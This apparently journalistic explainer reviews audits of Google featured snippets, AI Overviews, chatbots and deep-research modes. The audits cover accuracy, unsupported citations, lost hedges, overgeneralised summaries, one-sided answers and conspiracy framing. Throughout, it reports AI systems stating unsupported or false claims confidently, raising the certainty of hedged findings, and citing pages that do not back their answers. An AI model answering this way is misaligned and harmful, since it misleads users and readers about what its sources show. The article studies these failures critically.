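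The accuracy score doesn't separate false statements from vague ones, so the low scores don't mean that most of the snippets were false. Nguyen defined accuracy as the amount of factual information in a snippet, and attributed the low scores partly to snippets being too general. Low completeness scores were almost inevitable, since a snippet is a few lines long and a medication guide can run to several pages. Nguyen also reworded questions that hadn't produced a snippet at first, so the sample can't show how often patients would see answers like these.

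The omissions still matter to a patient who reads only the snippet before starting a new drug. Better material was also available, since Nguyen had selected only drugs with an FDA guide. Yet Google took only two of the 46 snippets from the FDA's website and 17 from RxList, a commercial drug-information site.

### What Google changed in 2022

In August 2022, Google announced that its systems could now use a new AI model, MUM, to check whether a snippet's callout agreed with other high-quality sources, even if those sources used different words. Google's example was a search for how long sunlight takes to reach Earth, with the callout "8 and ⅓ minutes". In the announcement, Google described this check only for callouts, not for the rest of the passage.

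Google also trained its systems to recognize questions with false premises. A search for when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln had returned a snippet with the correct date of Lincoln's assassination but no correction of the premise. Google reported that it now showed 40% fewer snippets in such cases. It also began to put a warning on some searches when its systems had little confidence in the overall quality of the results.

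The 40% drop was in how often snippets appeared, not how often they were wrong. If 100 questions with false premises had previously produced snippets, about 60 still would. Google didn't report how many sensible questions lost a useful snippet. It gave no figure for the consensus check, writing only that the technique had "meaningfully improved" callouts, and didn't explain whether the check can distinguish independent sources from copies. Search Engine Land's *Google steps up featured snippets with MUM* reports that Pandu Nayak, a Google search executive, was asked whether spammers could manufacture a consensus. He replied that snippets generally come from top-ranked results, which he hoped would not be spam.

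Even a check that worked perfectly might have missed the error about Los Angeles County, since many reliable pages would support the claim that Gomez represented a district there.

### Two answers on the same page

Lurie and Mulligan collected their snippets before these changes, as did Nguyen. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) uses results collected afterwards, in April 2025. The researchers ran 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care, using questions from a public log of Bing searches and reworded versions of some of them. An AI Overview appeared on 84% of the results pages and a featured snippet on 32.5%. Both appeared on 322 pages, so the researchers could compare two answers Google gave to the same question at the same time.

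The two answers conflicted on 32.3% of those pages, or 40.7% when the researchers compared only the highlighted text, which is all a hurried reader might look at. On 18.7% of the pages, the full answers gave different numbers. For example, one gave a few weeks or months for baby acne to clear up, and the other gave a few days to a couple of weeks. Another 11.8% differed in some other way, such as the conditions attached to their advice. The answers were direct opposites on only 1.8%, or about six pages.

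Two of the direct conflicts concerned food in pregnancy. An AI Overview warned that feta cheese can be unsafe, while the snippet included feta in a list of safe dairy foods. For lunch meat, the snippet gave the warning, while the AI Overview called the meat generally safe and recommended heating it. Feta made from unpasteurized milk can carry Listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage, and lunch meat is safer hot than cold. Each answer might be right about some feta or some lunch meat, but a pregnant woman who read only one might not learn when it applied.

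Hu and colleagues did not decide which answer was wrong in each pair, so "about a third" is not an error rate for snippets or for AI Overviews. When two answers are direct opposites, at least one must be wrong as worded. When they differ over a number or a condition, both or neither may be defensible. Agreement is also weak evidence that the answers are right, because both may have come from the same page.

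Only 11% of AI Overviews and 7% of snippets included advice to consult a health professional. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established which questions need this advice. A parent asking how long baby acne lasts may not need it, but a pregnant woman asking whether she can take Alka-Seltzer probably does.

Some of the study's evidence favours Google. The researchers rated the credibility of the websites that appeared most often. Sites with low credibility, such as shops and social media, accounted for 9% of the snippets' sources, compared with 17% for AI Overviews and 35% for ordinary results. Snippets came from business and shopping sites more often than ordinary results did (about 12% compared with 8%), but came rarely from forums such as Reddit. Google also held back some of its weaker AI answers. The researchers found 157 undisplayed AI Overviews in the code of the results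 pages. Where a snippet was also present, only 31% of these hidden answers were consistent with it, compared with about two-thirds of the visible ones.

A snippet can also depend on how the user phrases the question. Google admitted in its 2018 post that people who searched for "are reptiles good pets" and "are reptiles bad pets" got contradictory snippets, because its systems favoured pages that closely matched the wording. Hu and colleagues tested for this by asking each question in positive, neutral and negative forms, and found no statistically significant effect on the tone of AI Overviews. Only eight questions produced a snippet in all three forms, too few to show whether Google had fixed the problem.

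### Why these rates can't be pooled

Combining these studies into one error rate would be misleading, because the result depends on how many questions each team asked. Stone Temple's test produced about 3,715 direct answers, of which about 97 were not fully correct. Lurie and Mulligan's two rounds produced 1,889 snippets, of which 303 were misleading. Together, these give a failure rate of about 7%. If Lurie and Mulligan had covered ten states instead of one and found the same rate in each, the combined figure would have been about 14%, without any change in Google's performance.

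The teams also counted different things. Stone Temple counted incomplete answers as failures, whereas Lurie and Mulligan left out many unhelpful results because they wouldn't mislead anyone. Nguyen's pharmacists scored each snippet, without a cutoff for counting it as wrong. Hu and colleagues counted disagreements between pairs of answers and excluded every snippet that appeared without an AI Overview. Putting the results on one scale would require regrading the original answers.

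Google's search results also changed a great deal between 2017 and 2025. The earlier rates describe snippets from before the consensus check, and AI Overviews have since taken over part of the snippet's role. Law (2025), in *Goodbye, Featured Snippets*, reports that they appeared for over a quarter of the search terms in a sample of one million results pages. (Researchers have since audited AI Overviews on a much larger scale.)

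Measuring the overall error rate for snippets would require grading the answers to a random sample of real searches by the same standard, with common searches counted as often as they occur. Google has the search logs to do this. In its 2018 post, Google cited usage statistics and reports from paid raters as evidence that the "vast majority" of snippets worked well, but the only accuracy figure it gave was Stone Temple's.

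## How does an answer engine turn one page into a confident answer?

In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) describe asking Google in December 2025 who had won a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua. The fight was not until later that night, but an AI Overview said that Paul had won. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, made the claim.

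An outsider can't see how Google produced that answer. The companies document parts of the process, and researchers have built similar systems whose every step they can examine. Those systems show how an answer can lose information about how many sources it has, who wrote them and when, whether they disagree, and how sure their authors were. Commercial products may work differently, so this evidence is only a guide to what Google or OpenAI does.

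### Deciding whether to search

According to its documentation, Google shows an AI Overview when generative AI adds something to the ordinary results and when Google has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". It doesn't publish the criteria. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports the results of sending Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest.

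In the earlier study, Grossman and colleagues got an AI Overview for 8.1% of trending queries, but for only 4.8% when the topic had been trending for five days or less. They suggest that Google may be withholding Overviews while the facts are unsettled. If so, it failed to withhold one for the boxing question.

Chatbots don't always search the web. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that even with web search available, Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned no links for most informational and shopping queries until it was explicitly told to search.

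Even when an answer engine searches the web, its answer may not come from the pages it finds. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o snippets from the web and asked it to rank well-known products, an average of 16% of the names it ranked appeared in none of the snippets. For SUVs, Infiniti was missing from the snippets 73% of the time that GPT-4o ranked it, compared with 6% for Toyota.

GPT-4o seemed to depend more on the snippets when the subject was obscure, such as family lawyers in Toronto. Shuffling the snippets moved each name in the ranking by an average of 4.15 places for obscure subjects, compared with 2.30 for well-known ones. Swapping two names throughout the snippets moved the rankings only slightly more than shuffling did, so that test adds little evidence. Claims with only one source are often about obscure subjects, where the model has little other knowledge to compare with the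 page.

### Finding and ranking pages

Next, the system writes its search queries, and small differences in wording can change what it finds. Grossman and colleagues made cosmetic edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark. They scored the similarity of the source lists before and after from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). AI Overviews scored 0.49 after the edits and 0.69 when the researchers ran the same query twice. Ordinary Google results were steadier, scoring 0.74 and 0.86 respectively. When the sources changed more, the text of the AI Overview usually did too. An answer engine may change its sources in the same way when it rewrites a user's question.

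Asking who won the boxing match also implied, falsely, that the fight was over. A page that names a winner probably matches that question better than one that gives the start time.

Searching for both sides of a question is one way to reduce this problem. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) searched for opposite statements, such as the claims that the sweetener aspartame is safe and that it is harmful. Both searches returned many of the same pages, so one-sided wording may do less damage than one might expect.

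Many research systems then rank pages only by how closely their text matches the query. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that this treats all pages as equally valid, whatever their origin or credibility. Google's AI Overviews use a custom version of Gemini alongside Google's ordinary ranking systems, which do consider a page's authority. But Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search, so an AI Overview is not just a summary of the links below it.

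Researchers disagree about whether this different selection is better or worse. Xu and colleagues used ratings of news sites and found that the cited websites were more credible on average than those in the first-page results. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews drew less on popular websites and on government and educational institutions. The two teams used different queries and measures, so both may be right.

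Ranking also determines how many pages the model receives. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao et al., 2026) used a system that takes ten candidate pages, reorders them and passes the top five to the language model. If the page ranked sixth contains a correction, the model never receives it. The input looks much the same whether those five pages are the only ones on the subject or the first of five thousand, so a data void is hard for the model to detect.

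### Cutting pages into passages

Research systems often pass the model only the part of each page that best fits the question. Wan and colleagues reduced each page to plain text and divided it into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, which are words or parts of words. They used a smaller model to score how closely each window matched the question and kept the best one, which averaged 365 words. They did not separately give the model the page's address, publication date or headings.

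Short extracts can make pages appear to disagree when they don't. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", Google's search snippets gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, a 2025 study from Google Research, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues read the full articles and found that the dates referred to different events in the company's history, such as the start of a division or the release of a car. Because snippets often left out this context, the researchers used longer passages from the pages instead.

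The system then puts the passages into a prompt, the text that the model works from. In one prompt that Li and colleagues printed, each search result has an index number, a document identifier and its text, with no fields for the author, publisher or date. The text may contain some of these details, since many news articles start with the reporter's name. But a joke on social media may be recognizable only from the name or profile of the account that posted it. This could explain the boxing error, though nobody outside Google knows whether its model received the account's name.

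### What models do when passages disagree

Wan and colleagues gave models a yes-or-no question with two real web passages that supported opposite answers, and recorded which answer each model gave. Adding scientific references to a passage or making it sound more objective did not make the models more likely to give the answer it supported, and sometimes made them less likely to. Adding a line stating that the passage was about the question made them substantially more likely to. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old, and the test required them to choose one answer.

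Other early research cited by Li and colleagues found that adding citations and statistics to a page made it more visible in AI answers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Wan and colleagues' result, because an answer can quote a page at length without siding with it.

More recent models do respond to a source's standing when the prompt includes it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using fictional people, buildings and organisations so that the models could not know the answers from training. Each model saw two tables that differed on one fact, such as a person's date of birth, and were attributed to different sources. Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

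Repetition reversed this preference. When a social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. The effect was about as large when the second copy came from the same user as when it came from a different one. But when the researchers attributed a single table to two users, the models still favoured the government's. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, not to the number of people who supported the claim. On the web, where many pages copy each other, this could make one source count several times. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences.

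Nothing in the tables showed which fact was correct, so the best response was to say the question had no clear answer. When Schuster and colleagues added this option, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%. The test was multiple-choice and did not let models reason step by step, so a commercial answer engine might do better. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found a related weakness in a different test, where conflicting evidence tended to lower the models' confidence but the effect was not statistically significant.

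Models also overlook disagreement when they write their own answers. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B 100 questions, along with web pages that disagreed on the answers. They split each answer into claims and checked every claim against every page. With an ordinary prompt, between 51% and 54% of the claims were supported by at least one page and contradicted by another. The method counts partial support as support, so an answer that reports both sides should score lower on this measure.

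Asking the models for balance made little difference. The stronger of two such prompts reduced GPT-5.4 Mini's figure from 51.3% to 50.2% and raised Qwen3's from 53.9% to 55.8%. The researchers chose disputed questions, so these figures don't apply to ordinary ones. But Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which retrieval returned contradictory evidence for 25% of questions, even though the questions were unambiguous.

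There is some evidence that commercial products do this too. In September 2025, Liu and colleagues asked Perplexity, an answer engine, whether everyone should get vaccinated. Perplexity found reliable pages with differing views, but answered yes without mentioning exceptions such as allergies. Grossman and colleagues put 1,000 debate questions to Google, and 33.4% of the AI Overviews opened by taking a side, though some may have covered the other side further down. Only 5.6% of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash opened this way. Since Google makes both systems, it could probably make AI Overviews less decisive on such questions.

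The right response depends on why the pages disagree. Cattan and colleagues sorted 458 queries by the kind of disagreement in their search results:

| Relationship between the pages | Queries | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 161 | Answer directly |
| Their answers differ but can all be true | 115 | Combine them |
| They report conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Summarise the debate neutrally |
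| Some are out of date | 62 | Use the newest information |
| Some contain likely misinformation | 5 | Rely on the accurate pages |

The models tested often failed to respond appropriately, but did better when prompted to consider what kind of conflict they faced. Telling some kinds of conflict apart requires information that earlier steps may have removed. For example, a model can't reliably choose the newest page if it doesn't have the dates.

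### How hedges disappear

Words such as "may" and "suggests" mark a page's claim as uncertain, and "according to" shows whose claim it is. A language model can remove these words even when it is supposed to preserve the meaning.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rewrite 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. One report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for an X-ray feature, and a model's paraphrase presented it as the cause. To score the rewrites, the researchers had another model judge which version sounded more certain. They checked this method against the judgments of 129 people, and the judging model was closer to the group's consensus than the average person was.

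Between 38% and 64% of the paraphrased scientific sentences changed in certainty, depending on the model. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 Nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered certainty about equally often on the scientific sentences. On the radiology reports, Llama 3.3 lowered certainty more often than raised it.

Using a larger model did not solve the problem. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of them, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 changed certainty about as often as Nano (46% and 44%), although it raised certainty less often. Telling models to preserve certainty roughly balanced the increases and decreases, but about 40% of rewrites still changed the certainty.

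Hedges can also disappear gradually. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the radiology sentences repeatedly, 20% were more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If websites use AI to rewrite each other's articles, a claim may lose some of its hedges before an answer engine finds it.

Answer engines usually condense several passages rather than paraphrase a single sentence. In a test closer to this task, Belem and colleagues had models work from 500 complete academic abstracts. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and they increased it 3 to 11 times as often as they decreased it. The researchers call this initial evidence because they had checked the scoring of longer texts against people's judgments less thoroughly.

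### Summaries that claim more than the research

A summary can also exaggerate a finding by applying it to more people or circumstances than the study covered. In one study, weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, leaving out the doses, the length of the study and the comparison with a placebo.

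In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarized 200 abstracts from scientific and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. The researchers counted a conclusion as generalized if it described a whole category without saying how many members it applied to, reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They compared how often such conclusions appeared in the original texts and in the summaries.

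Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries did:

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse and, across the study, nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. Claude was the exception, and its summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they generalized.

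For full articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which specialists write for other doctors. The specialists' summaries did not generalize significantly more often than the articles themselves. The gap might be smaller in a comparison with university press offices and marketing departments, which have more reason to exaggerate.

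A generalized conclusion may still be true, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified it. Some of the changes they counted seem minor. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one type of irregular heartbeat, and a summary changed this to "does not significantly increase". Many people would report the result that way, but the present tense makes one study's finding sound like an established fact about coffee.

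Peters and Chin-Yee used models released by early 2025 and gave them the text directly, without a search, so the rates they found may not apply to current answer engines. They recommend setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, because this reduced the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%. But Belem and colleagues found that the same setting caused more changes in certainty, mostly increases, and that newer Claude models also changed certainty often. A setting or model that preserves a claim's scope may therefore still remove its hedges.

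### Why the wording comes out confident

Part of the reason may be the model's instructions. Li and colleagues' prompt calls for an answer "written by an expert using an unbiased and journalistic tone", with a citation for every sentence. It doesn't require the answer to mention how many sources agree or how certain they are. Readers may reasonably expect an expert to know the wider evidence on a subject, but this prompt restricts the model to the search results.

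The study tested defences against manipulated web pages, so it doesn't show how much this wording affects confidence. It also doesn't show what instructions Google or OpenAI gives its models. But Belem and colleagues' results suggest that the requested style can affect how certain a claim sounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 48% of scientific findings when it paraphrased them, and 75% when it rewrote them in the style of The New York Times. Its news versions often used phrases such as "Scientists have" and stronger verbs such as "discovered", which made tentative results sound established.

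Training may also encourage confident answers. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Belem and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that models came to favour confident phrases after this training. The reward models gave expressions of uncertainty lower scores, and the human raters also tended to mark them down.

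In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee proposed that this kind of training might also explain why summaries overgeneralize, but they did not test this directly. In 2026, Belem and colleagues considered it a possible cause of the lost hedges, but noted that the earlier research was about answering questions, not rewriting text. They tested another explanation, that models make a claim sound more certain when it fits what they learned in training, and found no meaningful correlation. Models may also have learned from science journalism, which uses few hedges. There is good evidence that training can reward definite answers, but nobody has shown that this is why models remove hedges from the pages they retrieve.

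### Attaching the citations

A reader who follows a citation may find the author, date and hedges that the earlier steps removed. But in Grossman and colleagues' study, AI Overviews had about nine sources on average, and Google showed only three of them unless the reader clicked to see the rest.

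## How well do the cited pages support AI search answers today?

Xu and colleagues sent 55,393 trending queries to Google and received 7,583 AI Overviews, with a median of eight references each. They extracted 98,020 claims from these answers and compared them with the cited pages. The pages didn't support 11.0% of the claims. They didn't mention 7.0%, and they contradicted or disagreed about another 4.1%.

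### Checking 98,020 claims

A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each Overview into single facts and reworded them so that each made sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name. The same model then compared each fact with the full text of the pages the Overview cited and gave the fact a label.

| Label | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | A page confirms that Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
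| Vague | 4.4% | The Overview gives an end time for the 2026 Oscars, but the page gives that time for the 2025 ceremony |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | The pages disagree about whether a film came out in 2023 or 2024 |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | The Overview has the Artemis II mission orbiting the Moon, but a page explains that it will only loop around it |
| Omitted | 7.0% | The Overview says that a ticket site sells Coachella tickets, but no page mentions the site |

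Xu and colleagues counted both clear and vague claims as supported, which was lenient in cases like the Oscars one. They also counted a claim as supported if any page in the Overview's list supported it, even if that page's link wasn't next to the claim.

Two people relabelled 100 of the claims, 20 from each category, and their final labels matched the model's on 98. In the other two, the model had overstated how well the cited pages supported the claims. The model was less reliable at extracting claims. In a sample of 100 Overviews, it missed 273 facts, about one in six, and nobody knows how well the cited pages supported them.

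Other parts of the method made the Overviews look worse than they were. The researchers couldn't collect text from YouTube, Facebook and similar sites, which supplied 14.2% of the references. If those pages supported every omitted or incorrect claim in the Overviews that cited them, the 11.0% would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is extreme, because *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports that between 1 in 25 and 1 in 5 claims had no support in the video that an AI search system cited for them, depending on the subject and the strictness of the check. The researchers' software also wrongly flagged some weather forecasts, because the figures on the cited pages had often changed by the time it read them. But climate and weather queries produced only 128 of the Overviews, so this can't explain much of the total.

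An average Overview made about 13 claims, so even a modest failure rate per claim affected most answers. The cited pages supported every claim in 42% of the Overviews and no claims in 64 of them.

### Credible websites and supported claims

Xu and colleagues found almost no relationship between the quality of a cited website and how well it supported the AI's claims. The correlation was about 0.045, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They rated websites from 0 to 1 using a score that combines several expert and crowd ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.000, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. They don't explain in the main text how they calculated the correlation, but a weak relationship is plausible because a model can misreport a good page or accurately repeat a bad one.

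The websites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.732 on the credibility score, compared with 0.645 for those in the first-page results. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) instead found that AI Overviews linked to significantly fewer high-credibility sources, and significantly more low-credibility ones, than ordinary results did.

The two teams measured credibility differently. Aral and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, which sorts news outlets into high, medium and low credibility, and they merged the medium and low groups. On their measure, replacing a trusted newspaper with a mediocre one counts the same as replacing it with a conspiracy site. Xu and colleagues suspect that this coarseness explains the disagreement. Their own score distinguishes the two cases and covered 60.5% of the Overviews' links, while Aral and colleagues had ratings for only 18.7%.

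The two teams also studied different searches. Aral and colleagues ran 11,372 queries in 2024 and 2025, mostly questions from older research collections, and simulated searches from up to 243 countries. Xu and colleagues used queries that were trending in the United States in spring 2026, about half of them about sports. Social media and other user-generated content made up 41.4% of the first-page links for these trending searches but only 14.2% of the Overviews' links. An Overview could therefore score higher on credibility than the first page just by citing fewer social media posts. That advantage may disappear on questions where the ordinary results are already good. If so, both teams could be right about the searches they studied.

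### Correct answers with inadequate links

Xu and colleagues checked whether pages supported the answers, but not whether the answers were true. The New York Times commissioned Oumi, an AI company, to test both and reported the results in April 2026, in an article the Miami Herald also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 difficult factual questions with known answers, which OpenAI built to test language models. It found that 85% of the AI Overviews were correct in October 2025, when Google was using Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and 91% were correct in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3.

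Many of the correct answers contained claims that their links didn't support. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) is the company's own account of the results. Oumi could fully assess 1,609 of the Gemini 3 Overviews. Of these, 630 were correct and had support for every claim. Another 842, or 57% of all correct answers, included at least one unsupported claim. The cited text supported 67% of individual claims.

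"Correct" here refers only to the answer to the question. If an Overview gave the right year for an event and then added two false details, Oumi still counted it as correct.

The upgrade to Gemini 3 seems to have made answers more accurate but harder to verify. Oumi compared the two versions on 158 questions for which it had usable results from both. Wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, while correct answers with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. Webb shows the last two figures as shares of all 158 questions, although the Times described them as shares of the correct answers. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. The increase is large either way, though the sample is small.

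The pages linked in Google's AI Overviews don't always support the answers. One Overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened on May 11, 1986. The Overview linked to a Facebook post by Marley's daughter Cedella, which didn't say when the museum opened; a travel blog that was inexact about the date; and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. Another Overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma in the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the organisation's website, which listed him.

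Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, told the Times that the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Google prefers a smaller version of the test whose answers it has checked. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by only about three percentage points. Errors in the answer key also can't explain why cited pages didn't support some answers, because Oumi measured support without using the key. Google's objection about what people search for is stronger, because the test's questions are deliberately hard and Google may do better on the easy ones that people ask more often.

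That objection also undermines the Times's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million, but this assumes every search produces an AI Overview. At the 13.7% rate Xu and colleagues found for trending queries, the figure would be about 7 million, and lower still if ordinary questions are easier than SimpleQA's.

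### Health answers in September 2026

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test with less favourable results. On September 16–18, 2026, the researchers sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. An AI Overview appeared for 96.4% of the questions.

The researchers used a public version of Oumi's claim checker, which found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could assess. The checker was stricter than people on a sample of 100 statements, so the researchers raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. One Overview included an instruction for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained it. In the Overviews, 20.8% of the statements made factual claims but cited no source.

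| Audit | Questions | Text used for checking | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | Trending searches | Full text of all pages the Overview cited, except social media | 89% |
| Webb (Oumi), early 2026 | Difficult factual questions | Only the passages that the citations pointed to | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Health questions | Pages cited for each statement | 57% |

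The falling percentages don't show that AI Overviews got worse during 2026, because the tests differed. Xu and colleagues gave each claim the most chances to pass by accepting support from any page on the list. Oumi checked only the highlighted passages, so it could mark a claim as unsupported when the evidence was elsewhere on the same page. The teams also used different AI models as judges. In Xu and colleagues' study, health claims had the highest support rate, at 94.8%, but they came from only 74 Overviews, all from trending searches. Half of the questions in the September test were at least 31 words long.

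Agnoli and colleagues also graded the Overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. GPT-4.1 did the grading, and in a check, its grades matched physicians' grades slightly better than the physicians' grades matched each other. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. For 2,065 of the questions, the physicians had named a specific false or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions made such a claim.

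Answers with better-supported statements were no more accurate. The correlation between support and the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, and Overviews with no citations scored about as well as those with them. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may answer mostly from what it learned in training, or write the answer first and then look for pages that fit. Or the pages themselves may be outdated. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

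Oumi's results suggest a somewhat stronger connection between support and accuracy. The cited text supported about 68% of the claims in the correct answers and about half of those in the incorrect ones. Support may therefore be a better sign of accuracy for simple facts than for medical advice. But a wrong answer with half its claims supported could still mislead a reader who checks only one link.

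### Chatbots and research agents

The audits described so far covered only Google's AI Overviews. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested several chatbots with web search, along with "deep research" modes, which run many searches and write a long report. It used 303 questions, 168 from a website about public debates and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The results date from August 2025.

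The researchers called an answer to a debate question *one-sided* unless it contained at least one statement for and one against. They called it *overconfident* if it was one-sided and its wording scored 5 out of 5 for confidence. They called a statement *unsupported* if it answered the question but no source the system listed supported it. They measured the share of sources that were *necessary* by finding the smallest set that supported everything the full list supported. If a system listed five sources and three were enough, it scored 60%.

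| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported statements | Necessary sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web search | 70% | 16% | 59% | 33% |
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 55% | 15% | 13% | 88% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80% | 11% | 54% | 33% |
| You.com deep research | 63% | 20% | 75% | 63% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 95% | 0% | 90% | 31% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63% | 6% | 98% | 6% |

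GPT-5 Deep Research did much better than GPT-5 with ordinary web search, so more searching can improve support. But You.com's deep research mode listed an average of 57 sources and still left three-quarters of its relevant statements unsupported. GPT-5 judged whether the sources supported the statements, and its judgments agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.62), so small differences between systems mean little.

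Copilot's answers were nearly always one-sided but never overconfident, which shows that cautious wording doesn't ensure balance. Some of the questions asked for reasons on only one side, so a one-sided answer to them isn't necessarily a failure. GPT-5 Deep Research argued for a ban when asked why we should ban bottled water, and against one when asked why we should *not* ban it. A user who saw only one of those reports could easily mistake it for a survey of the evidence.

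### News and conspiracy theories

The largest test of AI news answers relied on journalists rather than automated checks. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. According to the EBU, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major inaccuracies.

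Gemini was responsible for much of this. The full report by the EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers, while every other assistant was below 25%. These figures aren't comparable with the rates of unsupported claims above, because a true and well-supported statement can still have a missing or misleading attribution. The broadcasters have a stake in how AI companies use their work, but they are well placed to notice when an assistant attributes to them something they never reported. According to Aral and colleagues, Columbia University's Tow Center had earlier found ChatGPT's search "confidently wrong" in 146 of 200 attempts to identify the source of a quotation.

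The assistants may be improving. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in this one. The new study's overall figure was 45%, so the 37% presumably covers only the part that matches the earlier study.

AI Overviews can also make the opposite mistake and present a settled matter as open. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026), in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, collected Google results for a week in January 2026 on two conspiracy theories. Some of their searches used neutral terms and others the language of believers. The theories were that aircraft trails are part of a secret programme to modify the weather, and that "15-minute cities", a plan to put shops and services within a short distance of people's homes, are a scheme to monitor and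 control residents.

The Overviews generally rejected both theories, but often did little more than call them misinformation. They handled the aircraft trails theory better, perhaps because it is older and better known. On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the Overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. One described critics' fears about "control" as "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". Google replied that AI Overviews "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". Such matching may be part of the problem, because a query that uses conspiracy theorists' vocabulary is likely to match pages they wrote.

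These Overviews would do well on the DeepTRACE test for one-sidedness, which favors any answer with statements on both sides. They could also pass a support test if the cited pages contain the theorists' claims. Neither test measures whether both sides deserve to be included.

### Nobody has counted independent sources

A cited page can support a false claim, as Germain's hot-dog post did. Even when the claim is true, finding it on one page doesn't show that anyone else has confirmed it. Xu and colleagues marked a claim as clear if a single page stated it, so a claim would get the same label whether it rested on one blog, eight copies of that blog, or eight separate investigations.

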